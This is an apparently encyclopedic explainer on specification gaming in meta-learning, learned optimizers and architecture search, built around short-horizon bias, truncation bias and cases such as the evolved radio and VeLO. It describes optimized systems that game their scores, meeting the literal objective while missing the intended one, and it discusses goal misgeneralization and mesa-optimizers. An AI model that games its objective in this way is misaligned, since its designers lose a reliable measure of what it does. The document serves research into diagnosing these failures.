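# Specification gaming in meta-learning, learned optimizers and architecture search

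## Outer loops, inner learners and what counts as gaming

Meta-learning uses machine learning to produce learning algorithms. In ordinary neural network training, a person chooses the network's structure, the rule that adjusts it and a few settings by hand. In meta-learning, and in the neighbouring field of architecture search, a second optimization process makes some of these choices. It trains or runs a candidate, scores it, and uses the score to decide which candidate to try next. This work goes back to about 1990, and researchers have repeatedly seen the score improve when the result they wanted did not.

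Tuning a learning rate is a simple example of an outer loop around an inner one. A neural network contains adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss measures how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a little at each step, and the learning rate sets how far they move. Nobody knows the best rate in advance, so an engineer trains the network three separate times, for 100 steps each, at rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and keeps the rate that gives the lowest final loss. The training runs are the inner loop, and the search over rates, which a person or a script can do, is the outer loop.

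The loss after 100 steps is the meta-objective, which the outer loop optimizes. The engineer's intended objective is more likely a low loss after a full run of perhaps 100,000 steps, which the procedure doesn't measure. Engineers use short runs because full runs take too much compute. This substitution can produce short-horizon bias, where the outer loop selects for fast early progress even when that makes the final result worse.

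### The two-level problem in symbols

The notation of Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, fits most of the systems that follow. Let $w^{(t)}$ be the weights after $t$ inner steps and $\ell(w)$ the loss on the task. One inner step applies an update rule $u$, which has parameters $\theta$ of its own:

$$w^{(t+1)} = u\left(w^{(t)}, x, \nabla_w \ell, \ldots;\ \theta\right)$$

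Here $x$ is a batch of data and $\nabla_w \ell$ is the gradient of the loss. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to reduce an outer loss $L(\theta)$. Metz and colleagues use the average of $\ell$ as $L$, on either the training data or separate validation data. In the learning-rate example, $\theta$ is a single number and the rule is $u = w - \theta \nabla \ell(w)$. If $J(\theta)$ is the loss the designers care about, the problem is a $\theta$ with a low $L(\theta)$ but a high $J(\theta)$.

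Why not simply set $L$ equal to $J$ and score the full run? Cost is one reason. Another appears when the outer loop uses gradients, which means running the inner steps (an unroll) and differentiating through all of them. For the learning rate, Metz and colleagues derive the effect of $\theta$ on the loss after $T$ steps. One can build up their result a step at a time. Let $s_t$ be the rate at which the weights after $t$ steps change as $\theta$ changes, with $s_0 = 0$:

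$$s_{t+1} = (I - \theta H_t)\, s_t - g_t, \qquad \text{effect of } \theta \text{ on the final loss} = g_T \cdot s_T$$

The vector $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and the matrix $H_t$ holds the second derivatives (the curvature). A small change in the learning rate shifts the weights at every step (the term $-g_t$), and each later step multiplies the shift so far by $I - \theta H_t$. If these factors stretch some direction, $s_T$ can grow exponentially with $T$. Long runs then become erratic functions of $\theta$. When Metz and colleagues trained a small network for only 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, the runs started out alike and ended in drastically different places. Designers therefore have a reason to shorten the horizon, the number of inner steps that the score covers.

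The four kinds of outer loop discussed here differ in what $\theta$ stands for. In a learned optimizer, $\theta$ holds the weights of a small network that replaces a hand-written update rule such as Adam. Metz and colleagues trained one with a single hidden layer of 32 units and about a thousand parameters in all. It computed the next value of each weight in the network being trained from the weight's current value, its gradient, running averages of past gradients and the step number. In a few-shot meta-learner, which must learn a new task from a handful of examples, $\theta$ is whatever the learner carries from task to task. The outer loop trains it on many tasks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the aim of such multi-task meta-learning as finding a learning rule that will work on unseen tasks. In architecture search, $\theta$ is the structure of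 the network, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect. In the newest kind, $\theta$ is the text of a program, sometimes the program that organizes how a language model tackles a task, and a language model proposes the edits.

### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their opening example is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block over instead. They blame the task description, not the learning algorithm, which worked properly. A stronger algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

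Two points in their account also apply to outer loops. First, they use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. For an outer loop, that means the horizon, the set of training tasks, the starting weights and the code that computes the score. Second, they concede that no objective test separates a hack from a welcome surprise. Move 37, which startled human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016, came from the same sort of search as the flipped block and differs only in that people were glad of the result.

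Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. Before such lists existed, researchers shared these stories mostly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues published the first large collection from digital evolution, where researchers breed programs, circuits and simulated creatures by mutation and selection, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and sorted them into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to biology.

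Two of the 32 come close to meta-learning. In one, researchers evolved networks that could change their own connections during their lifetimes, and rewarded them for learning which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by reversing its last result, without learning anything about the objects. Shuffling the order fixed the problem. In the other, researchers let evolution set its own mutation rate, expecting better results, and the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are immediately harmful, so switching them off raised fitness in the short run but ended further adaptation. The effect disappeared in a setup that did not force selection to favour short-term fitness.

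A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in August 2026 with 26 accounts from across machine learning, representing more than 100 researchers. The scientists involved supplied 16 of the accounts for the collection, and the rest come from their papers, interviews and blog posts. The collection divides gaming into cases where the reward itself is faulty and cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment has an exploitable flaw, though Dharna, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Neither collection shows how often gaming happens, since the editors picked stories for being surprising. The published record may understate it, because, as Lehman and colleagues note, papers by convention report the final successful experiment and leave out the attempts that went wrong.

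### The evolved radio

One of the stories that Dharna and colleagues retell is worth following in detail, because its score is simple enough to write down. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady wave, at 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor. Layzell left capacitors out and gave a genetic algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could wire them together in any combination. The algorithm built each candidate in real hardware and scored it as follows:

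$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output's amplitude is $a$ and its frequency is $f$, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart; $k$ is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady frequency. Ten transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell rewarded amplitude even when the signal was only noise, to give the search a gradient to follow. The 60-hertz floor excluded hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 hertz.

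Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 megohms. The designers had foreseen mains hum and blocked it, but they wanted a lasting oscillation and the test took only 20 samples at 100-microsecond intervals. Over those 2 milliseconds, the stray signal was steady enough to earn a good score.

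### Overfitting, poor search and goal misgeneralization

When Layzell swapped the transistors in his genuine oscillators for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some of the circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. This is closer to ordinary overfitting, because the circuits did what the designers wanted under the test conditions but failed to keep doing it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard account, in which several functions can do equally well on the training data but differ on new data, and training may settle on one of the bad ones. When the "data" are whole tasks, the result is meta-overfitting, which means good performance on the outer loop's own tasks and worse performance on new ones.

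Overfitting and gaming can be hard to tell apart, but it helps to consider what would fix the problem. The usual fix for overfitting is more data of the same sort, while gaming generally requires a change in what the score measures or how the environment works. More 2-millisecond samples in the same laboratory would have left the radio's score high, and more rounds of strictly alternating food and poison would have taught those networks nothing more. The distinction can blur in practice, because a pattern like the alternation is both a quirk of the training tasks and a gap in the specification.

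An outer loop can also fail to improve the score it is optimizing. Metz and colleagues used an outer loop to tune Adam's learning rate for a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, starting at 0.001, close to the best value. Every inner run lasted 10,000 steps. To avoid the exploding gradients described above, they cut the run into windows and computed the outer gradient within each, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the learning rate, moving it away from the best value, and the outer loss rose. The gradients from a few early windows pushed the rate up strongly, while those from the many later windows each pushed it down weakly, and the sum pointed roughly against the true gradient. With windows of 1,000 steps or more, the outer loop reached a lower outer loss.

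Each window's gradient is exactly right for a different score, the loss inside that window with its starting weights held fixed, so it is fair to say that the search succeeded at an objective nobody had written down. This still differs from gaming, in which the curve for the chosen loss looks fine. Here the result got worse by the outer loss that the experimenters had chosen, and anyone watching the curve would have seen it.

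Goal misgeneralization is the hardest of the three to keep separate. Shah and colleagues use the term for a system that received correct feedback throughout training but competently does something unintended in new conditions. They describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. At test time they substituted a partner that went in the wrong order. The agent followed it, steering past obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, although it could observe those penalties and could have started exploring for itself. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition, which requires that the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting but that its behaviour fits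 a different goal instead. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues closely resembles the learning-rate example. In a small grid world, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and shields protect it from monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so gathering shields is useful. Later the monsters were mostly gone, but the agent kept gathering shields instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the reward was right at every step. Under Krakovna and colleagues' broad reading of "specification", the episode length is part of the specification, so the fault lies there.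 Both descriptions seem defensible for the grid world. In the two-level problem, however, the horizon is part of $L(\theta)$ itself. "Gaming" is therefore the better term for a learner that does well over 100 steps and badly over 100,000, because it has met the objective as written.

### Selection by the outer loop or pursuit by the learner

Every case in this field raises the same question about where the fault lies. Did the outer loop exploit the score by choosing this particular learner, or does the learner itself pursue something that nobody intended? For a learning rate the answer is easy, since a single number pursues nothing. The radio is as clear. Ten transistors and some switches had no aim of deceiving a frequency meter; the genetic algorithm kept whatever scored well, and a receiver scored well. (The circuit did not learn anything during its 2 milliseconds either, so it illustrates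 the outer half of the problem only.)

The question is harder when the outer loop produces a system that observes and acts over time. The strongest version of the second answer is that the learner is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective, which may differ from its training objective. Weaker versions require only that its behaviour fit an unintended goal, as with the agent that followed its partner. Both answers can also be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and also get a system that generalizes badly from it.

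Some outer loops blur the division between outer loop and inner learner by design. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and, in the version that *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, including their weights. This selects behaviour directly, whereas an outer loop that tunes only a learning rate influences it indirectly. A behaviour that looks like the learner's own strategy may therefore be there because the outer loop kept and copied learners that had it.

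If the outer loop exploited the score, the designers can correct the score and search again, as they did with the shuffled food and poison. If the learner pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training, the score may already be correct, and general improvements can make the system's behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. A better world model should make the system less incompetent in new situations, but if the reward model is systematically biased, it also lets the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

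## Why scoring only a few training steps favours small learning rates

Short-horizon bias can be severe when an outer loop tunes a learning rate. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues tuned learning rates with a horizon of 100 steps, which was typical of research at the time, and the resulting rates were several orders of magnitude too small.

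The loss surface often resembles a long valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently towards the minimum. Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data, so the weights jitter between the walls. A high learning rate moves them along the floor quickly but keeps the jitter large. Cutting the rate reduces the jitter and lowers the loss within a few steps, but makes progress along the floor much slower. After a short run, this slower progress has had little effect on the loss compared with the drop from reduced jitter.

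### A worked example with two weights

Wu and colleagues study this trade-off in a model called the noisy quadratic. Each weight $w$ has its own curvature $h$. At every step the optimizer sees a parabola with the correct curvature but with its minimum moved from zero to a random point $c$, which has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The gradient is $h(w-c)$, so one step of gradient descent without momentum, at learning rate $a$, gives

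$$w' = w - ah(w-c) = (1-ah)\,w + ah\,c$$

Let $A$ be the average of $w^2$ over the random draws. Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, because $c$ is independent of $w$ and averages zero:

$$A' = (1-ah)^2 A + a^2h^2s^2$$

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds fresh noise. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the unavoidable minimum, is $\tfrac12\sum hA$ over all the weights. With a horizon of one step, the outer loop picks the rate that minimizes this sum after the next update. Setting the derivative to zero gives the greedy rate:

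$$a_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\sum h^2 A}{\sum h^3 (A + s^2)}$$

Two weights are enough to show the bias. The steep weight has $h=1$, $s^2=1$ and a starting $A$ of 1, and the flat weight has $h=0.01$, $s^2=100$ and a starting $A$ of 100. The noise follows Wu and colleagues' choice of $s^2 = 1/h$. Each weight contributes 0.5 to the excess loss at the start, for a total of 1.

The greedy rate begins at 0.505. After one step, much of the steep weight's remaining error is noise, which a lower rate would average out. The greedy rate therefore falls to 0.34, then 0.26, and reaches 0.10 by the tenth step and about 0.017 by step 300. A patient schedule holds the rate at 0.5 for 250 steps. During those steps the steep weight's $A$ settles at 1/3, while the flat weight's $A$ shrinks by 1% a step. For the last 50 steps the patient schedule lowers the rate through 1/4, 1/5 and so on to 1/53, which removes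 most of the noise.

| Excess loss | Steep weight | Flat weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, after 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Patient, after 10 steps | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Greedy, after 300 steps | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Patient, after 300 steps | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

An outer loop that scores 10 steps will choose the greedy schedule, which finishes with more than eight times the excess loss of the patient schedule. The two loss curves cross at around step 50, well before the patient schedule begins to decay.

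### Why it takes both noise and uneven curvature

Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy sequence of learning rates is optimal when there is only one weight. Putting the greedy rate into the update gives $A' = As^2/(A+s^2)$, which is smaller whenever $A$ is smaller, so reducing the error as much as possible now also leaves the least error at every later step. The proof extends to many weights if they all share the same curvature and noise. When the curvatures differ, two sets of weights can have equal loss but need very different numbers of steps to reduce it. Error in a steep direction can be removed in a few steps at any time, whereas error in a flat direction takes hundreds, and the one-step score adds the two together without accounting for this difference.

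Without noise, there is no jitter to damp. On a noise-free quadratic, an outer loop that greedily chooses both the learning rate and momentum produces the conjugate gradient method, which reaches the lowest loss that any gradient-based optimizer could reach at each step. If the outer loop greedily chooses only the learning rate, the result is steepest descent, which zigzags across the valley and is not optimal.

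This analysis suggests two fixes that don't change the horizon. Large batches reduce the noise, and a good preconditioner makes the curvature more even by rescaling the weights. Wu and colleagues leave open whether existing optimizers can do either well enough.

### Schedules fitted to short and long horizons

Wu and colleagues first tested the theory on a quadratic with 1,000 weights, this time with momentum. They fitted a full schedule to minimize the loss at step 250 and compared it with the greedy schedule and the best fixed settings. The final losses were 4.25 for the fitted schedule, 63.86 for the greedy one and 42.19 for the fixed settings, so adapting the rate greedily did worse than not adapting it. Under the fitted schedule, the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell during the first 50 steps but dropped sharply once the rate began to decay. Without the noise, the greedy and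 fitted schedules matched.

The long-horizon score also had a loophole, because it counted only the loss at step 250. The fitted schedule at first let the loss grow enormous before that step, which would be unstable in a real network, so Wu and colleagues had to cap the learning rate.

In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) later solved a similar problem exactly. They computed the best schedule for a linear regression of 1,000 steps by optimizing all 1,000 learning rates separately. This schedule keeps the rate high and flat for most of training and then drops it sharply. The high rate makes progress in the flat directions but causes some instability in the steep ones, which the final drop reduces. But on small image and language models, they found that the best schedules raised the rate gradually over the first 10 to 30% of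 training, then lowered it more gently.

Wu and colleagues also ran their test on a network with two layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used schedules of the form

$$a_t = \frac{a_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

and fitted the initial rate $a_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ at horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponent differed by more than two orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest horizons. After 20,000 steps, the schedule fitted at 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one fitted at 20,000. The gap in classification errors was less drastic, but the 100-step network was still severely undertrained, and even the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

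Under this formula, halving the learning rate within 100 steps requires a $\beta$ of about 35. With that exponent, the rate falls by a factor of more than $10^{24}$ by step 20,000, and training effectively stops long before then. A score based on only the first 100 steps doesn't penalize this later decay.

Adjusting the learning rate during training did not avoid the problem. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Wu and colleagues looked five steps ahead and made 100 outer updates for every 10 ordinary training steps. The starting settings varied widely, but the learning rate soon fell to a very small value in every run, and progress was then slow.

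They also tried removing the noise from the lookahead by using the same batch of data for all five steps. This caused the opposite failure, with learning rates becoming very large and training turning unstable. The likely reason is that such a lookahead does not penalise big steps towards whatever fits a single batch, while in real training the next batch is different.

Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, to rule out a poor search as the cause of a bad result. In early trials, a weaker search had sometimes left the settings stuck at values that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, since a better search method would then produce worse training. The bias does not arise in few-shot learning, where the real task lasts only a few steps, so scoring those steps measures what the designers want.

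### When the objective is right and the gradient is wrong

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop followed accurate gradients, but its objective covered too few training steps. Inaccurate gradients can also favour small learning rates. When Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate, the outer loss covered the whole run, but gradients computed over short windows moved the rate in the wrong direction.

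The two-weight example reproduces this. Suppose the learning rate stays constant for 300 steps and the score is the excess loss summed over all of them. The best constant rate is about 0.38. If the search starts at 0.2, the true derivative of the score is about −125, so the rate should rise. Now suppose the run is cut into 300 one-step windows, with the weights at the start of each window treated as fixed. The first five windows push the rate up and the rest push it down. Their derivatives add up to about +30, which has the wrong sign.

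The windows give misleading scores because they leave out delayed effects. A step along the flat direction lowers the loss at every later step, but only the gains inside its window are counted. Together the windows include about a third of the added loss in the steep direction and less than 1% of the benefit in the flat one. A search that uses these scores settles at a learning rate near 0.06, where the average excess loss is 0.44 instead of 0.31.

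*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) uses "truncation bias" and "short horizon bias" interchangeably, but it helps to separate them because they need different fixes. If the stated score gets worse over its full horizon, as it did for Metz and colleagues, the problem is probably the gradient. If the score improves while complete training runs get worse, the problem is the objective, and a better gradient will only optimize the wrong objective faster.

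### What better gradient estimators repair

Differentiating through the whole run removes truncation bias but brings back the exploding gradients of long unrolls. Metz and colleagues also found this problem when tuning momentum for a single weight on a loss curve with two valleys. With low momentum the weight stops in the first valley, and with slightly more it crosses into the second, deeper one, so over long runs the final loss changes almost in jumps as momentum increases. Near a jump, the gradient is enormous but of little use for predicting which momentum values are better beyond a very small range.

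One remedy is to blur the outer loss. Instead of $L(\theta)$, the outer loop minimizes the average of $L$ over random perturbations around $\theta$, which smooths the jumps. Evolution strategies, a family of methods that needs only the values of $L$ and no derivatives, can estimate the gradient of this blurred loss:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\, L(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

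Each $\epsilon_i$ is a random perturbation with standard deviation $\sigma$. The method runs training once for each perturbation and moves $\theta$ away from perturbations that gave a high loss. This estimate does not explode because it does not involve a long product of curvature matrices. Metz and colleagues combined it with an ordinary gradient of the same blurred loss, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance. The ordinary gradient's variance was about five orders of magnitude lower early in outer training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later.

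Evolution strategies still need a complete run for every update, and applying them to short windows brings the truncation bias back. Persistent evolution strategies, the method that Vicol and colleagues introduced, avoid this with two changes. Each perturbed copy of the training run carries on from its own weights when a new window begins, instead of returning to a shared state. The method also adds up all the perturbations that a copy has received so far, and multiplies the loss in window $t$ by that sum:

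$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \cdots + \epsilon_t)\, L_t$$

The estimate therefore links losses late in the run to early perturbations, so it includes the delayed effects that separate windows miss. The sum of $\hat g_t$ over all the windows equals, on average, the gradient of the blurred loss.

Vicol and colleagues first tried the persistent method on a small artificial problem in which short unrolls give a gradient of the wrong sign. Ordinary truncated gradients failed to converge with windows of 1 or 10 steps and needed about 100 to move in the right direction. The persistent method, with 1,000 copies, performed almost identically to an exact method. They then repeated Wu and colleagues' MNIST schedule test with a 5,000-step run, split into windows of 10 or 100 steps. Truncated evolution strategies ended in a poor region of the settings, while the persistent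 method found the right one. The persistent method also worked with validation accuracy as the score, which most gradient methods cannot use because accuracy changes in jumps.

In a test on a small language model, the variance of the method's estimate first fell and then grew linearly as Vicol and colleagues divided a run into more windows. Because the outer loop changes $\theta$ during a run, the current weights partly reflect older values of $\theta$, an effect called hysteresis. Smaller outer steps reduce hysteresis but slow the search. The most important limit is that an unbiased estimator gives the gradient of whatever score the designers chose, so if that score covers 100 steps, the search will find the best settings for 100 steps.

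Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that the mix of runs used to train a learned optimizer can also shorten the effective horizon. Training now commonly uses persistent evolution strategies, but it often draws the length of each run from a log-uniform distribution, which favours short runs. If lengths range from 100 to 10,000 steps, half of the runs are shorter than 1,000 steps. Every run also starts from fresh random weights, so the outer loop repeatedly trains on the early steps. Huang and colleagues save the state at which an earlier run reached its lowest loss and restart some runs from there. Frequent restarts made outer training unstable, so at first they also had the learned optimizer imitate a hand-written one.

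Another approach is to change the inner training rather than blur the outer loss. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that computes exact gradients through thousands of training steps by saving a few intermediate states and recomputing the others when needed. On standard training routines, these gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, as the earlier work would suggest. Modest changes to the inner network, such as moving its normalization layers and scaling down its outputs, made the outer problem much smoother and reduced accuracy only slightly. With these changes, the method found a CIFAR-10 learning-rate schedule that matched one from a grid search.

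### Cases where a longer horizon hardly helped

Removing the bias does not always improve the result. The main counter-evidence comes from Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), who adjusted the learning rate, momentum and weight decay during a single training run in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. Their methods looked back only five steps. To measure the effect of this limit, they shortened training until it was feasible to differentiate through the entire run, using 200 steps on three small regression datasets and 1,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The table gives the average final test loss (mean squared error for the regression datasets and cross-entropy for Fashion-MNIST) when the outer loop followed exact gradients over either five steps or the full run.

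| Dataset | Five-step horizon | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Energy | 30 ± 4 | 14 ± 3 |
| UCI Power | 100 ± 10 | 49 ± 8 |
| Kin8nm (× 1,000) | 52 ± 4 | 32 ± 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.450 ± 0.005 |

Using the full horizon took 30 to 50 times as much computation. It cut the loss by more than a third on the regression problems but made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the simpler datasets are more like Wu's quadratic. They speculate that on Fashion-MNIST the outer search gets stuck in local optima of similar quality whatever the horizon.

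A further test on UCI Energy used the original training length of 4,000 steps. The full-horizon search did much worse, with a median test error of 6, against 0.34 for the five-step search. This is weak evidence that the bias is harmless, because the full-horizon search had the budget for only 30 updates of the settings, while the five-step search made 400. The full-horizon search also restarted training after each update, so it had to find one good constant setting, whereas the five-step search could vary its settings during training. The result does show that many biased updates can work better than a few accurate ones when the budget is fixed.

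Another result from Clarke and colleagues is consistent with Wu and colleagues' warning about weak searches. On the full-length Fashion-MNIST task, Clarke and colleagues' approximate gradients gave an average loss of 0.369, while exact gradients over the same five steps gave 0.386. Clarke and colleagues suppose that errors in the approximation kept the search from moving so directly toward the short-horizon optimum.

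### Refitting at several horizons

The bias may therefore be severe or negligible on a given problem. A builder can check by tuning the same settings at several horizons and seeing whether the best values change. In the MNIST experiment of Wu and colleagues, this check would have revealed the bias, since the decay exponent changed by two orders of magnitude. Naganuma and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small language model, with schedules expressed as fractions of the total run. The best peak learning rate barely changed with the horizon, and the fraction of training spent raising the rate stayed about the same, but longer runs favoured a gentler decay. For that model, a builder could tune the peak on short runs with some confidence but would need longer runs to tune the decay.

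Comparing only two run lengths can hide how the best learning rate changes with length. In the two-weight example, the constant rate that gives the lowest final loss is about 0.18 for a run of 10 steps, 0.44 for 100, 0.35 for 300 and 0.18 again for 1,000, so comparing only 10 and 1,000 steps would show no change. A low rate works best in the 10-step run because it damps the jitter. By 1,000 steps, progress along the flat direction is nearly complete, so most of the remaining loss again comes from jitter.

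This reversal happens because the noise from a constant learning rate never clears, which suggests adding a short decay before taking the score. Wu and colleagues tried this on their 1,000-weight quadratic. Small rates gave a lower loss after a given number of steps at a fixed rate, but larger rates did better when 50 steps of decay followed, and the two sets of curves showed little relation to each other. Comparisons between optimizers have a similar problem. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that one method can lead while the learning rate is high and lose its lead during the decay, so a comparison before the planned end can pick the wrong one. Under the popular cosine schedule, the planned length of the run affects the rate at every step, so a checkpoint halfway through is not equivalent to the end of a run half as long. To test several run lengths, a builder can instead hold the rate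 constant on one long run and branch off a short decay at each length.

Sometimes the learning-rate decay barely changes how settings rank. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports a test of different lengths of warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises. On a model with 100 million parameters, the ranking just before the decay mostly matched the ranking after it. The exceptions came at intermediate points in training and at higher peak rates, where longer warmups did relatively better after the decay. The test used a single random seed, but in this setting an early score appears to be a fairly reliable guide to the later ranking.

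## Learned optimizers run beyond the conditions they were trained in

A learned optimizer replaces the fixed update rule with a neural network, whereas a learning-rate schedule can only lengthen or shorten the rule's steps. The outer loop therefore has more freedom, but the finished optimizer can fail in more ways. It may train a model well for 10,000 steps and ruin it by step 100,000, or handle small image classifiers but diverge on a language model.

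One way to distinguish gaming from plain breakdown here is to check whether the harmful behaviour raised the score. Small learning rates did, because they lower the loss after 100 steps. In a breakdown, the outer loop never scored the optimizer under the conditions where it fails, so training did not select for the harmful behaviour or determine what the network would do there.

### Inputs and outputs

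One standard design, known as small_fc, is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units that runs separately for every weight in the model being trained. Huang and colleagues list its 39 inputs. They include the weight's value, its current gradient, averages of past gradients over several time spans, averages of squared gradients like those in Adam, and eleven numbers that encode the step count. The network puts out a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which give the update

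$$w' = w - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants, usually 0.001.

In a long run, the step-count inputs move outside their training range. Each has the form $\tanh(n/\tau - 1)$, where $n$ is the step and $\tau$ is a fixed constant between 1 and 100,000. Huang and colleagues trained their small_fc baseline on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the input with $\tau = 10{,}000$ rises only from −0.76 to −0.66. By step 50,000 it has reached 0.999, a value the network was never trained to respond to.

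This problem dates from the start of modern work on learned optimizers. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to optimize small image classifiers over 100 steps. It beat Adam and other hand-designed rules, kept its lead when they ran it to step 200, and also worked on a larger classifier. It stopped working when they changed the classifier's activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit.

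In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska and colleagues (2017) drew the length of each meta-training run from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some runs were very long. Their optimizer then trained large classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, about as well as tuned hand-designed methods for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, after which the loss levelled off.

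### VeLO at 100,000 steps

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest attempt so far to train past these limits, a Google project. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). The optimizer, also called VeLO, has two levels. A recurrent network with 512 units handles each block of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix. It takes as input summary statistics of the block, the current training loss and the fraction of the planned run that is complete. Its output sets the parameters of a second, tiny network with four units per layer, which computes the update for each weight.

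VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the last step of a complete run. This avoids short-horizon bias for any run length within the training range, because it scores the optimizer at the end of the run the user cares about. In 10,000-step runs on 83 small benchmark tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

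For most of meta-training, run lengths ranged from 200 to 20,000 steps. Metz and colleagues tested a version of the optimizer from this stage on five models for up to 100,000 steps. Some trained well, but on others the loss rose and fell erratically or ended much higher than necessary. A classifier with batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals passing through it, became unstable, and two small language models trained poorly.

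Two workarounds helped. The first was to combine the gradients from ten batches of data before each VeLO step, so that a run of 100,000 batches took only 10,000 steps. Training became more stable and reached lower losses. This suggests that VeLO had been breaking down outside its training range rather than gaming its score, because the workaround changed neither the optimizer nor the score and only brought the step count back within that range. The evidence isn't conclusive, because combining batches also reduces gradient noise, which may help by itself.

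The second workaround was to continue meta-training on runs of 200 to 200,000 steps. This took a lot of compute, but it removed the instability and greatly improved the language-model results. It widened the range of run lengths without changing how the optimizer was scored, which is also how one would expect to repair a breakdown. But Metz and colleagues moved to larger training tasks in the same phase, so the longer runs may not explain the whole improvement.

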